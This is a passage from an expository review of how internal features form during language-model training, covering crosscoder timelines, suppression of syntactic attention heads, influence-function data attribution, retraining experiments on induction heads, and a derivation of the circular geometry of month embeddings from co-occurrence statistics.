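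Previous-token features form before induction features, as we would expect if induction features depend on them. But previous-token features are also simpler, so they might have formed first even without this dependence. The dependence is plausible because of the mechanism in the finished model, and the timeline is merely consistent with it.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports another sequence of abilities, in OLMo-2 models that had to supply labels using examples in the prompt. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights could both copy a repeated label at the earliest checkpoint tested, after 10,000 steps. The smaller model later learned to withhold a label when none occurred twice. Only the larger model learned to retrieve a label by its class, and that ability came last. Since the smaller model learned to copy and withhold but never to retrieve, the first two abilities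 are not enough to produce the third. Because both models could already copy at the first checkpoint, the study cannot show when that ability formed.

### Causes of performance and causes of features

Ge and colleagues also tested how the features affect the model's answers. In one task, a model must complete "The teachers near the desk" with "are" rather than "is". For each checkpoint, they estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answer. Features for plural nouns became important first, followed by features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". Removing a few dozen of the features that contributed most disrupted performance at checkpoints throughout training. On most tasks, keeping only those features restored it.

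*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) made similar estimates with crosscoders trained on two or three checkpoints at a time. Early in Pythia-1B's training, the features that mattered for agreement included one for the letters "ans", as in "vans". Later ones responded to prepositions or to plural nouns for people. The features kept changing after accuracy had levelled off, so a network can do a task equally well with different features at different times.

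Ge and colleagues describe their results as "causal connections between feature evolution and downstream performance". Their tests measure a feature's causal effect on a task. Like ablations of a finished network, they cannot support a claim about which ingredient of training produced the feature. Repeating them at 32 checkpoints shows only what the feature was doing at each checkpoint.

Such tests do bear on the usefulness claim, since they can show whether a feature helped while it was forming. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for a more direct link to the training loss. They used probes to find the directions that encode 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of name, at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They then calculated how sensitive the loss was to activity along those directions.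 If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's activity, and π is the share of its squared length that lies in the concept's k directions out of d, their measure is

engagement = log₂[π / (k/d)].

In a layer with 2,048 dimensions, 16 random directions would capture 1/128 of the total on average. If a concept's 16 directions capture 1/32, the engagement is 2. Wang and colleagues subtract the engagement of a probe trained on random labels and call the result Concept Energy.

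The loss's sensitivity to a concept's direction reached its first clear peak before the steepest rise in the probe's performance for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B. The usefulness claim predicts this order, and the evidence comes from the period when the features were forming. But the same directions may carry other information that affects the loss, and sensitivity to a direction does not show that the resulting updates built the feature. One way to test this would be to remove the part of the gradient along a concept's direction during training and see whether the concept still formed.

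### Units that matter early and less later

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied a possible case of vestigial features in ResNet-50, a network for sorting photographs. Some of its units respond mainly to one category, such as cranes. The study measured this with the index

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

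where μ_max is the unit's average activity for its favourite category and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 has an index of 0.5.

Earlier research had found that many of these units could be removed from a trained network with little harm, so it was puzzling that networks develop them at all. Ranadive and colleagues found that selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, or pass through the training images. In the early and intermediate layers, it then fell quickly over the next few epochs. Removing the most selective units generally did more damage in the first epochs than later, but at every stage it did less damage than removing random units.

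The researchers then added a penalty on selectivity in those layers during training. Applying the penalty from the start made the networks considerably less accurate, but delaying it by one to five epochs left them almost as accurate as networks trained without it. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in a finished network are left over from an early phase of training in which they were necessary.

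The timing of the penalty clearly mattered, but the harm may not have come from the loss of selective units, since a young network might be sensitive to any strong penalty. Penalising some irrelevant property from the start would have tested this. The early phase was also less critical than the main result suggests, because networks slowly recovered if the penalty ended after the first few epochs. The experiment also doesn't show what produces the selective units, only how they affect training. The researchers suggest that the units arise as crude shortcuts while the network still behaves almost linearly, but their evidence is that the layers resemble one another most when selectivity is high.

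### How much of the continuity comes from the dictionary

A crosscoder's shared list assumes that a feature means much the same thing whenever it is present. If a direction responded to the word "trainers" at step 2,000 and to sports coaches in general at step 50,000, the crosscoder could not easily represent this as one feature that changed. It would have to blend the two patterns or use two entries, and one entry would seem to vanish as the other appeared.

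Ge and colleagues found cases of such splitting. Three features in their largest dictionary were active on long passages of repeated text, but during separate periods of training. Across dictionary sizes, each checkpoint after step 2,000 used almost exactly one feature for this concept, but larger dictionaries contained more such features in total. Some of the apparent births and deaths in a timeline may therefore depend on the dictionary size the researchers chose. The team considers splitting rare and mainly limited to very active features.

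The decoder norm can also mislead. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. With the original type of crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared to exist only in the chatbot. Many of them were also present in the earlier model, but the penalty on using features had shrunk their norms for that model to zero, or other entries had represented the same information. A crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalizing their use largely avoided the problem. Ge and colleagues use a penalty based on the function tanh, which levels off for large contributions and so puts less pressure on strong features. For small contributions, however, tanh(u) is approximately u, so the penalty acts much as it does in the original type, and a weak early form of a feature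 could still disappear from the timeline.

Conversely, a feature's use can change while its norm stays the same. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied a later stage of training, in which a small "student" model writes solutions and a "teacher" model scores every token. The shared list cannot show which model activates a feature, so the researchers devised a way to read the student's features separately before and after this stage. With one teacher, a feature for the word "Wait" was active 35% less often afterwards. Yet in all three experiments, the training created no new features that the crosscoder could detect, and the activity rates of over 98% of frequently used features changed by less than 20%.

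The share of short-lived features also depends on the choice of checkpoints, so it is not a fixed property of the model. He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the readout of Pythia-1B, the matrix that converts the last layer's activity into a score for each possible next token. About 24% of the crosscoder's features peaked early and then decayed. When they fitted a new crosscoder without the checkpoints before step 256, the share was 0.02%. This drop is expected, because the new crosscoder had no data on features that existed only in those early steps.

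Even a simple probe can show changes during training that didn't happen in the model. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) followed six directions for moral concepts through 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B. The first analysis showed spikes at every multiple of 5,000 steps. These came from randomness in training the probes and vanished when the researchers fixed the probes' random seed.

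### What the order of events can settle

A cause cannot come after its effect, so knowing when features formed can rule out some explanations. In Pythia, Ge and colleagues found that the loss fell rapidly at first while the model learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Most emergent features had not yet formed, so they cannot have produced that fall. A feature present before a chatbot's final stage of training did not originate in that stage, although the stage may have changed how the model uses it.

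Ruling something out in this way requires accurate dates. The last eight checkpoints in the Pythia study are about 14,000 steps apart, so we can't tell which of two features formed first if both formed within the same gap. A date also depends on what one measures. A study by He and colleagues found that by step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly from the last layer of Pythia-6.9B whether a sentence needed a singular or a plural verb, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Someone who relied on the model's answers would date the information too late, and might wrongly rule it out as a cause of something that happened before the answers improved. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) describes a similar delay in OLMo-2-7B, which organised facts by their order of mention before it could use that order to answer questions.

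Timing constrains the sequence claim most tightly. If induction features formed without earlier previous-token features in even one run, the earlier features would not be necessary for induction features to form. Seeing the expected order in many runs would support the claim, but both kinds of feature might still depend on a third development, or take different amounts of time to learn. Settling this requires an intervention, such as changing the data so that induction heads form sooner, or suppressing the attention heads that track grammar to see what fails to develop.

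In Pythia, for example, He and colleagues found that the readout reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600. The learning rate, which rises gradually at the start of training, reached its maximum at step 1,430, so the end of this warm-up was an obvious possible cause. The sharp turn that Ge and colleagues observed at around step 1,000 falls in the same window.

To test the explanation, He and colleagues trained four small models, each with 31 million parameters, from the same initial weights. Halving the warm-up did not change when the readout's features typically peaked, but changing the readout's own learning rate did. The typical peak came at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate. The models were small and each setting was run only once, so the experiment does not establish what happened in Pythia. But it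 supports an ingredient claim about timing that Pythia's checkpoints alone could not, because they all come from runs with the same warm-up.

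## Experiments that change the data or block a structure during training

He et al. tested their explanation by changing only the learning rate. Researchers can also change the training text, which can show what a feature came from, or stop a structure from forming inside the model, which can show what later depended on that structure.

### Attention heads that match grammatical relations

BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the rest of a text. The standard version has 144 attention heads. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues treated each head as a simple classifier. For a given word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction. They then checked these predictions against newspaper articles annotated for grammar.

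In "The bird builds nests", "nests" is the direct object of the verb "builds". One head picked the right verb for a direct object 86.8% of the time. The best rule based on position alone, which always chooses the word two places to the left, was right 40.0% of the time. Another head linked words such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for a positional rule.

Results for other relations were weaker. For compound nouns, the best head scored 70.4%, against 70.2% for a positional rule, and no head parsed whole sentences well. Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, also found heads that specialise in single relations, but none that parsed whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline.

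The match is partly due to training. Clark and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct a sentence's grammatical structure from its words and the attention of all BERT's attention heads, and it linked 77% of words to the word they grammatically depend on. The same kind of probe did much worse on a copy of BERT that kept its trained embeddings but had random weights everywhere else.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested the importance of such heads in translation models. They multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate and resumed training with a penalty on open gates, so that the least useful heads shut down first. In an English–Russian model, removing 38 of the 48 heads that process the English sentence lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by only 0.15 points. Heads that attended to a neighbouring word or a grammatically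 related one shut down last.

In the study of sudden drops in the loss, Chen and colleagues compared 25 BERT models trained with different seeds. How well a model's heads matched grammatical relations did not correlate significantly with its loss or its grammatical ability. So a good match and harm from removing the heads may not show that these heads underlie a model's grasp of grammar, although the two together would usually pass as strong evidence for it. The grammar test used 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model is right if it gives the correct sentence a higher score.

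The missing correlation does not rule out a causal role. All 25 models had developed heads of this kind, and *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* suggests that the differences between seeds may have been too small to affect grammar. A model may also need only a certain amount of this structure and gain nothing from more. Testing whether grammar depends on these heads requires models that lack them.

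### Suppressing the heads during training

Chen and colleagues first trained BERT normally with three seeds and saved checkpoints. About 20,000 steps into training, the match between attention and grammar rose abruptly, and the loss began to fall steeply. Soon after the match levelled off, the models' scores on the grammar test jumped. This order is consistent with the heads helping a model learn grammar, but both changes could also have had a common cause.

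They therefore trained further models with an extra term in the loss:

L = L_pred + λ Σ γ(i, j).

L_pred is the usual loss for predicting hidden words. The sum runs over pairs of grammatically related words, which an automatic parser identified in advance. For each pair, γ(i, j) is the strongest attention from word i to word j in any head, plus the strongest attention from j to i. A positive λ raises the loss when related words attend to each other, which suppresses the structure, while a negative λ lowers the loss and encourages it.

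The table gives averages over three seeds. The loss covers only the prediction of hidden words. Guessing would score 0.50 on the grammar test.

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
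| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither the abrupt rise in the match nor the later jump in grammatical ability clearly occurred. Promoting the structure made both happen earlier, in the same order. These results are much better evidence that the structure contributes to the later jump than the order of events in normal training is, because changing when the structure developed also changed when the jump occurred.

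The experiment also gives some support to the usefulness claim. Models that could not form the structure had a higher loss throughout later training. Early on, however, they briefly had a lower loss than the normal models. Their loss dropped at around step 6,000, well before the normal models' steep fall, apparently because they had learned to use words from further away in the text. Suppressing the structure for only 3,000 steps made models slightly better at step 100,000, but this advantage was gone by step 300,000. Rewarding the structure throughout training made the loss much worse. Syntactic attention was therefore useful, but it competed with another useful strategy, and matching human grammar more closely did not make the models better.

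The results also depended on when the researchers lifted the penalty. If they kept it long after the alternative strategy began to form, the abrupt rise in syntactic attention never came. Models did worst when the researchers lifted it while that strategy was still forming.

The main weakness is that the penalty may have suppressed more than syntactic attention. Syntactically related words are often adjacent, so penalizing attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words, and the suppressed models did attend less to nearby words. This could have caused some of the damage to grammar. Penalizing attention between unrelated words that are equally close together would have tested this possibility. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the decisive factor may be something closely associated with syntactic attention rather than syntactic attention itself.

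Even a perfectly targeted penalty would not explain where the heads come from, because the experiment tests how the heads affect grammatical ability. The researchers changed the training objective, but the term they added rewards or penalises the heads directly, so its success does not explain why ordinary word prediction also produces them. All the models also learned from the same books and Wikipedia articles. Testing whether the heads depend on word order, for example, would require training on text with the words shuffled and checking whether the heads still form.

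### Estimating the influence of one example

Retraining a model without each training example to measure that example's effect would take far too much compute, so influence functions estimate the effect instead. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted this method to single parts of a language model.

Let R(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, and let θ* be the weights that minimise it. Now suppose that one example, z, counts for slightly more, so that training minimises

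R(θ) + ε L(z, θ),

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z and ε is a small number. Deleting the example corresponds to ε = −1/N. At the new minimum, θ_ε, the gradient of the whole expression is zero:

∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.

The gradient of R was zero at the old minimum. Close to that point, it grows in proportion to the distance moved:

∇R(θ_ε) ≈ H(θ_ε − θ*).

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Substituting this into the previous equation, and evaluating the gradient for z at the old minimum, gives the change in the weights:

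θ_ε − θ* ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The term −∇L(z, θ*) is the direction in which the example pushes the weights. Multiplying by H⁻¹ reduces the push in directions where the average loss rises steeply, because the rest of the data strongly favours the old weights there. If f is a quantity of interest, such as the strength of a feature, its change is its own gradient multiplied by the change in the weights. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

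I(z, f) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

A positive influence means that giving the example more weight would raise f.

The estimate is accurate for small changes and poor for large ones, as a model with one weight shows. Suppose the average loss is (θ − 3)² and the loss on z is (θ − 5)². The old minimum is θ = 3, where H is 2 and the slope of the loss on z is −4, so the estimated change is −ε × (1/2) × (−4) = 2ε. If f increases by 0.5 for each unit of θ, the influence is 0.5 × 2 = 1. For ε = 0.01, the estimated new minimum is 3.02 and the exact value is 3.0198. For ε = 1, the estimate is 5 and the exact value is 4.

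### Restricting the estimate to one attention head

Researchers usually choose the loss on a test example as f. Chen, Luo and Pan instead used a measure of what one part of the network does. For an induction head, they repeated blocks of random tokens and measured how much the head's output directly raised the score of the correct next token. Because the tokens were random, the model could not succeed by remembering familiar phrases. For a previous-token head, f was the average attention that the head paid to the previous token.

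They also restricted the gradients and the Hessian to the weights of the head in question, which makes the calculation feasible. Even so, in the smallest model they used, 8,192 weights determine where a head attends, so the Hessian for these weights alone has about 67 million entries. They approximated it with two much smaller matrices, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other describing how the gradients at the outputs vary together. They then corrected the estimated curvature along the main directions of the two matrices.

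Each training sample was scored by comparing its gradient with the product of the approximate inverse Hessian and the gradient of f. The ranking of the samples was similar with a different random seed.

The restriction leaves out indirect effects. A text might strengthen a previous-token head and so make it easier for an induction head to form, but the induction head's score covers only changes to that head's own weights. Chen, Luo and Pan recognise this limitation and note that adding up influence along the whole pathway would make it hard to separate the two heads.

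The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum, but these heads form within the first 2,000 of Pythia's 143,000 steps, when the weights are still changing quickly. Deleting a large group of samples also breaks the assumption that the change to the data is small. For both reasons, an influence score is only a prediction about retraining until someone retrains the model to test it.

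### Retraining without the influential samples

Chen, Luo and Pan ran such tests on four Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights. In each model, they chose a strong induction head and scored all the samples from the steps around its formation. For the smallest model, they scored 1,024,000 samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999 and selected the 100,000 with the most influence. They also selected about 10% of the samples in the other models, except that in the largest they repeated about 12%.

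The researchers then retrained the models from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint. In one set of runs, they excluded the selected samples from the weight updates, which amounts to deleting them. In another set, they added extra copies of the samples. They scored each attention head by how much it attended to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

Deleting the selected samples delayed or weakened the induction heads in all four models, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or adding the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Previous-token heads responded in the same way to the samples selected for them. These experiments changed the data and measured the effect on a feature, so they support an ingredient claim in a way that blocking the syntactic heads could not.

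The most influential samples were full of repetition. They included LaTeX and XML (formats for mathematical documents and structured data), program code, database records and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg" many times. Repetition plausibly made these samples influential, because a model can predict repetitive text by copying what came earlier, but the samples might have shared something else that mattered more.

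The researchers added control samples with similar repeated sequences of two and three tokens, similar sources and similar entropy. These had less effect than the selected samples, so short repetitions and the type of document do not fully account for the influence. The researchers also used a language model to extract about 900 patterns from the 2,000 most influential samples and to write programs that generated new text with the same patterns. Adding this artificial text raised the induction scores at the end of the observed interval by about 10% to 16% (from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest model), so the original content of the samples is not essential.

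In the smallest model, samples selected for one induction head affected the others similarly. But in the 160-million-weight model, one head's score fell by 0.26 after an intervention while other heads grew stronger, as if they had taken over its role. So a claim about how induction heads in general originate may be correct even if the same claim about one particular head is not.

### When the heads form and whether they form

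The models eventually reached similar induction scores whether the researchers had deleted the influential samples or repeated them. The results therefore show only that the samples are necessary for the heads to develop on schedule, although Chen, Luo and Pan call them necessary for the heads' development.

The choice of step can hide this distinction. Suppose, in an invented example, that an induction head forms at step 1,500 in normal training and at step 1,700 without the influential samples. At step 1,600, the comparison

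P(head | do(samples kept)) with P(head | do(samples deleted))

would suggest that the head depends entirely on these samples. At step 2,000, it would suggest that they make no difference. Both results would be correct, but a claim about the cause of the head would be misleading without the step.

Further experiments confirm that no small set of samples is responsible for the heads. When the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples in the period when the head forms, the head's score still rose appreciably. Influential samples were also spread evenly over the whole period, although the heads formed abruptly. Replacing the influential samples from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later steps worked about as well. A sudden supply of unusual text therefore did not cause the heads to appear suddenly. The effects of a steady supply of samples seem to accumulate,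 with the most repetitive samples each contributing more.

The training text still contains plenty of repetition after losing a tenth of its samples. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) removed the reward for copying much more thoroughly. Its 1-billion-weight models still read the whole text, but a token did not count toward the loss if it and the token before it had already appeared as a pair. At the second mention of "Ada Lovelace", for example, the prediction of "Lovelace" would not count. This excluded 31.7% of all tokens from the loss.

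In normal training, 12 of the 128 heads at some point directed more than 80% of their attention in the way an induction head does. The altered training produced only one such head, and its score rose gradually rather than abruptly. As a control, the researchers excluded the same number of tokens at random for the first 5,000 steps. At that point, the control model could continue a repeated random sequence with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the model that got no credit for copying.

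Training on copyable tokens therefore strongly affects whether a model develops many strong induction heads, at least within the 19,900 steps of the experiment. Şahin and colleagues also cite work by Wang and Murfet on a model with 3 million parameters, in which changing the weight given to selected tokens could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads. These results differ from those of deleting influential samples because the interventions left different amounts of the relevant signal in the training data. Any one page of XML may matter little to the final result, even if repetition as a whole matters much more.

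Repetition is not the whole explanation, because the altered models kept a weak tendency toward induction. To look for its source, Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer in a partly trained model and inserted it into the same model with its initial random weights. This output contained information about the previous token, and inserting it raised the highest induction score in the later layers from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were among those with the highest scores at the end of normal training. The initial weights therefore seem to have influenced which heads became induction heads, and training then strengthened them.

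### Does the data affect the ability through the heads?

Researchers have long suspected that induction heads give language models in-context learning, the ability to learn from examples and other information in a prompt. Chen, Luo and Pan measured this ability by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the first 50. They found that deleting the training samples that help induction heads weakened the ability, and repeating those samples strengthened it. They regard this as direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning.

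The experiment changed the data, though, and the data could have affected the heads and the ability separately. Repetitive text might teach a model several ways of using earlier tokens, only some of which involve induction heads. Chen, Luo and Pan acknowledge that an unmeasured common cause remains possible. The experiment therefore supports claims about how the data affected the heads and the ability, but does not establish that one produced the other.

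Şahin and colleagues compared a normal model with one that had little training in copying. They used 34 tasks in which a model must produce an answer rather than copy it, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". The altered model averaged 19.5% accuracy and the normal model 20.6%. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, the altered model averaged 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%. The altered model did worse on the usual measure based on late and early tokens, but this measure mostly reflects copying. On tokens that a model could not copy, the two models improved by about the same amount over the course of a text.

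The two studies are compatible if in-context learning covers several abilities. Induction heads and repetitive text are closely connected with copying, but a model can acquire other forms of in-context learning without many strong induction heads. The main comparison used one seed, but two more seeds and a larger model with 2.8 billion weights gave similar results.

### Substitute causes

Deleting data may have little effect because the data never mattered, or because the remaining data can substitute for it. Ablation has a similar problem when another pathway compensates for a missing feature. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) studied the effect of the remaining data directly. They measured skills rather than internal features, but the difficulty applies to both.

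One of their skills was responding to check in chess, where a player must deal with an attack on their king. Such positions made up about 7% of the training data. The researchers trained some models normally and trained others to predict only a fraction of the replies to check. They compared models that performed equally well on the rest of the data, so that a general difference in progress could not explain the result. Keeping only 10% of these targets delayed the skill, but removing the same number of random targets did not.

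Other models trained on games without checks. At the first check in each test game, they ranked the player's move above every other legal reply 65% to 68% of the time, compared with 68% to 71% for normally trained models. They had evidently learned from ordinary positions much of what makes a good reply. Models without training on replies to check mainly lacked the rule that check restricts the choice of moves. One model that received no credit for replies to check gave about half of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had been safe, while a normally trained model gave them 2%.

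Marosi and Antal describe the combined effect in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. If f is the fraction of the relevant targets that the model trained on, then

odds(f) = f × odds(1) + (1 − f) × odds(0).

Here odds(1) are the odds for a model that trained on all the targets, and odds(0) are the odds for a model that trained on none, with both at the same level of general progress. In an invented example, the first model succeeds 90% of the time, so its odds are 9, and the second succeeds half the time, so its odds are 1. A model that trained on a tenth of the targets would then have predicted odds of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, a success rate of 64%. If the rest of the data had taught nothing about the skill, the odds would be 0.9 and the success rate 47%. A version of this relation closely predicted the results for chess checks, and for the capitals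 of countries in a model with 7 billion weights. For other skills, the relation needed an additional fitted parameter.

When the researchers restored the missing targets, the chess models learned the skill with less than 1% of the data they would have needed from the start, not counting a brief warm-up without those targets. An equally difficult rule with scrambled moves took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real one. The models had therefore already learned something specific to chess that made the missing skill easier to acquire, beyond a trained network's general ability to learn quickly.

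If a researcher deletes every text about a concept, retrains the model and still finds a feature for the concept, those texts were unnecessary. They may still have produced the feature in the original run, before other data could. To find what replaced them, the researcher also has to remove the likely alternatives. Marosi and Antal did this by also withholding credit in other positions where a careless move would expose the king. Their estimate of how much the remaining data contributed fell by 63%, compared with 33% or less when they removed random groups of positions.

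Substitution also limits what one can learn by adding up influence scores. The formula treats the effect of deleting two examples as the sum of their separate effects. If either of two documents is enough to teach a model a fact, deleting one changes little, but deleting both removes the fact. In other cases, training on either document alone can have little effect, while training on both has a strong one.

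### Retraining and measuring an internal feature

The same approach can test the origin of features for more familiar concepts. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes language models trained on text with different amounts of toxic material, which developers often filter out. Models trained on more toxic text were better at recognising toxicity, and their internal features for it were less entangled with other features. They produced more toxic output at first, but this was easier to reduce after training. Beyond a certain amount, adding toxic text seemed to make the feature harder to steer.

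This is evidence for an ingredient claim about an internal feature, because the amount of toxic text is the cause and the form of the feature is the effect. The evidence concerns how cleanly the models represent toxicity, and it doesn't show that a model needs toxic text to form any such feature. A model could plausibly learn about toxicity from news reports or discussions of insults instead.

Correlations in existing data are easier to obtain than experimental results, but they are weaker evidence of cause. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examined relations such as the one between "John Lennon" and "The Beatles". The more often such terms occurred in the training text, the better a simple linear formula could reproduce how the model gets from one to the other. The correlation was strong enough that a term's frequency could be estimated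 from the model's internal activity. But common terms also tend to appear in more varied contexts and alongside other common terms, which could also explain the result. Retraining the model with the frequency of selected terms changed, and their contexts kept as similar as possible, would help separate these explanations.

Influence functions could suggest which texts to change, but most existing estimates have not yet been tested by changing the data and retraining. Chen, Luo and Pan also ranked training samples for induction heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, where retraining was too expensive. For the larger model, the top samples included lists of similar search phrases and tables of monthly figures. They also tried the method on SAE features from Pythia-70M. For a feature that seemed to represent LaTeX math notation, the most influential samples contained similar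 notation. These samples may have produced the feature, or they may merely resemble the text that activates it now. Only retraining without them could distinguish these possibilities.

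## Deriving features from the statistics of the data

The experiments that deleted text or blocked a structure started from a feature that was already known. A theory can instead start from the training data and predict a feature's form before anyone looks inside the network. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) do this for the months of the year in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. Earlier research had found that language models represent the months as points around a circle, in calendar order. This matches how people think of the year, but the match does not explain how the circle arose. Karkada and colleagues derive the circle from how often each pair of months occurs close together in text.

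### What word embeddings learn

The derivation applies to word embeddings, which assign each word a fixed list of numbers. The best-known method, word2vec, learns only from pairs of words. It goes through a body of text and adjusts the lists so that words that often occur near each other get similar lists.

Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which i and j occur near each other. If words occurred independently, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M records how far each pair departs from this:

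Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)].

The entry is 0 for a pair that co-occurs as often as chance predicts. It is 0.67 for a pair that co-occurs twice as often, −0.67 for one that co-occurs half as often, and −2 for one that never does.

The importance of this matrix comes from an earlier result by Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. Word2vec compares two words by their inner product z, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. The team simplified the loss with an approximation that is accurate for small z, and weighted the pairs so that common words would not dominate. Up to that weighting, the loss for one pair is then

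Pᵢⱼ(z²/4 − z) + PᵢPⱼ(z²/4 + z).

Its slope is zero when z = Mᵢⱼ, so training pushes the inner product of each pair toward that pair's entry in the matrix.

The embeddings cannot match every entry of the matrix M, because a vocabulary of 25,000 words has over 300 million pairs and each word's embedding has at most a few thousand numbers. The best approximation uses M's eigenvectors. An eigenvector v is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by M, so Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. Training recovers the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and word i gets the coordinate √λ vᵢ along each of them.

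The 2025 paper by Karkada and colleagues also solves for the course of training. From small random weights, each component stays near zero for a while, grows quickly and then levels off. This takes a time of about

τ = (1/λ) ln(λ/v₀),

where v₀ is the component's initial variance. If v₀ is 0.0001, a component with an eigenvalue of 10 takes 1.15 units of time and one with an eigenvalue of 5 takes 2.16. The sequence in which features form therefore follows from the text, and one can calculate it without any checkpoints. Each component also lowers the loss by an amount proportional to λ², whatever the others do. In larger networks the usefulness claim is hard to test because many features change at once, but in this model it follows from the mathematics.

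The simplified model is close to word2vec. After training on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, it completed 65.1% of a standard set of analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", compared with 68.0% for word2vec. The two models also learned similar components, the three largest of which corresponded to biography, government and geography.

### Why the months form a circle

Karkada and colleagues then assume that, in language, the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them. January and February should be related in the same way as November and December. This is called translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount doesn't change their co-occurrence. In the matrix, Mᵢⱼ = C(j − i), where the function C is the same in both directions and wraps around at the end of the year.

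In an invented example with four seasons, the entry is 1 for a season paired with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.2 for opposite ones.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Spring | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Summer | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Autumn | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The list 1, 0, −1, 0 assigns a number to winter, spring, summer and autumn, in that order. Multiplying it by the winter row gives 1 + 0 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.2, and the other rows give 0, −1.2 and 0. The result is 1.2 times the original list, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.2. Shifting the list by one season gives 0, 1, 0, −1, which is another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, because the matrix stays the same when every season is shifted by one. Used as coordinates, the two lists put winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0)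 and autumn at (0, −1), which are four points around a circle.

The two lists are a cosine and a sine, sampled four times a year. For twelve months, take a cosine that completes n cycles a year and multiply it by the row for month i:

Σ C(h) cos(2πn(i + h)/12) = [Σ C(h) cos(2πnh/12)] cos(2πni/12).

The sums run over all intervals h. The right side follows from expanding the cosine of the sum. The expansion also produces sine terms, but those for h and −h cancel because C(h) = C(−h). The bracket is the same for every month, so it is the eigenvalue. A sine with n cycles has the same eigenvalue, and together the two waves place the months around a circle.

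The cycle of months appears in the text because people tend to write about neighbouring months together. This derivation uses that pattern without referring to the sun or the calendar. The feature matches the human concept because that concept shaped the text.

### How large each component is

Symmetry makes the components waves, but their sizes depend on how fast co-occurrence falls as the interval grows. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found a roughly exponential decline. Let the year have a length of 2, and let s be the distance over which co-occurrence falls by a factor of about 2.7. The amplitude of the waves with n cycles a year is then

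aₙ = √(2s / (1 + s²k²)), with k = πn.

The illustrative value s = 0.5 corresponds to three months. For n = 1, s²k² is then 2.47, so the amplitude is √(1/3.47), or 0.54.

The formula is exact only in the limit of many evenly spaced words. For twelve months, one can calculate the eigenvalues from the sum in brackets instead. With the same exponential decline and the same scaling, the results are close:

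| Cycles per year | Limit formula | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

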